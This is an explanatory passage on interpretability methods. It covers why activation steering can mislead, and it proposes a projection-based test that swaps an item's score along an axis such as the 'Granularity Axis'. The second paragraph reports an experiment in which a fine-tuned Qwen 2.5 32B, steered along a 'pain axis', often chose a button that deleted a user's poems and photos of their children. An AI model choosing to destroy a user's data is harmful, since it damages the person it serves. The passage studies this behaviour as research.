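Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the added vector. But steering can push activations beyond their usual range, so ordinary variation along the axis may still have no effect on the model's output. Steering also adds any confounds the axis contains. If the Granularity Axis partly measures institutional vocabulary, steering along it could make answers sound larger in scale only because they use more of that vocabulary.

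Steering a model along a direction can produce behaviour that does not occur in ordinary use. Tagliabue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B a choice between a button that deleted a user's poems and photos of their children and a button that did nothing. The model chose deletion 0% of the time without steering, 13% with random directions and 75% with the pain axis. They then tested the unsteered model after 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or gaslit it, which are kinds of conversation that raise scores on the axis. It chose deletion in none of 560 trials. The researchers note that the model might still choose milder harmful options in such conversations.

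The steered choices may not reflect a preference either. The steered model was asked in separate prompts which button was better to press and which was worse, and in 52% of cases it named the harmful button both times. At half the steering strength, most choices were close to the unsteered model's.

The result can also depend on which random directions are used, so a comparison with only one could be misleading. In four comparisons between harmful and harmless buttons, no more than 5 of 100 random directions produced harmful choices as often as the pain direction. On five other buttons, described as relieving the model's pain but with some drawback, 22 of the 100 did at least as well as the pain direction on average.

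A closer test of natural use changes only an item's score on the axis, and keeps it within the range that the model normally produces. If v is the axis, with length 1, and t is the score of another item, the analyst replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v

For the Granularity Axis, an analyst could replace the worried parent role's score on the axis with the central bank governor role's score, leave every direction at right angles to the axis unchanged, and check whether the answers become larger in scale. If they do, the model responds to differences along the axis as large as those that occur in normal use. If they don't, the model may still use the concept through other directions or layers.
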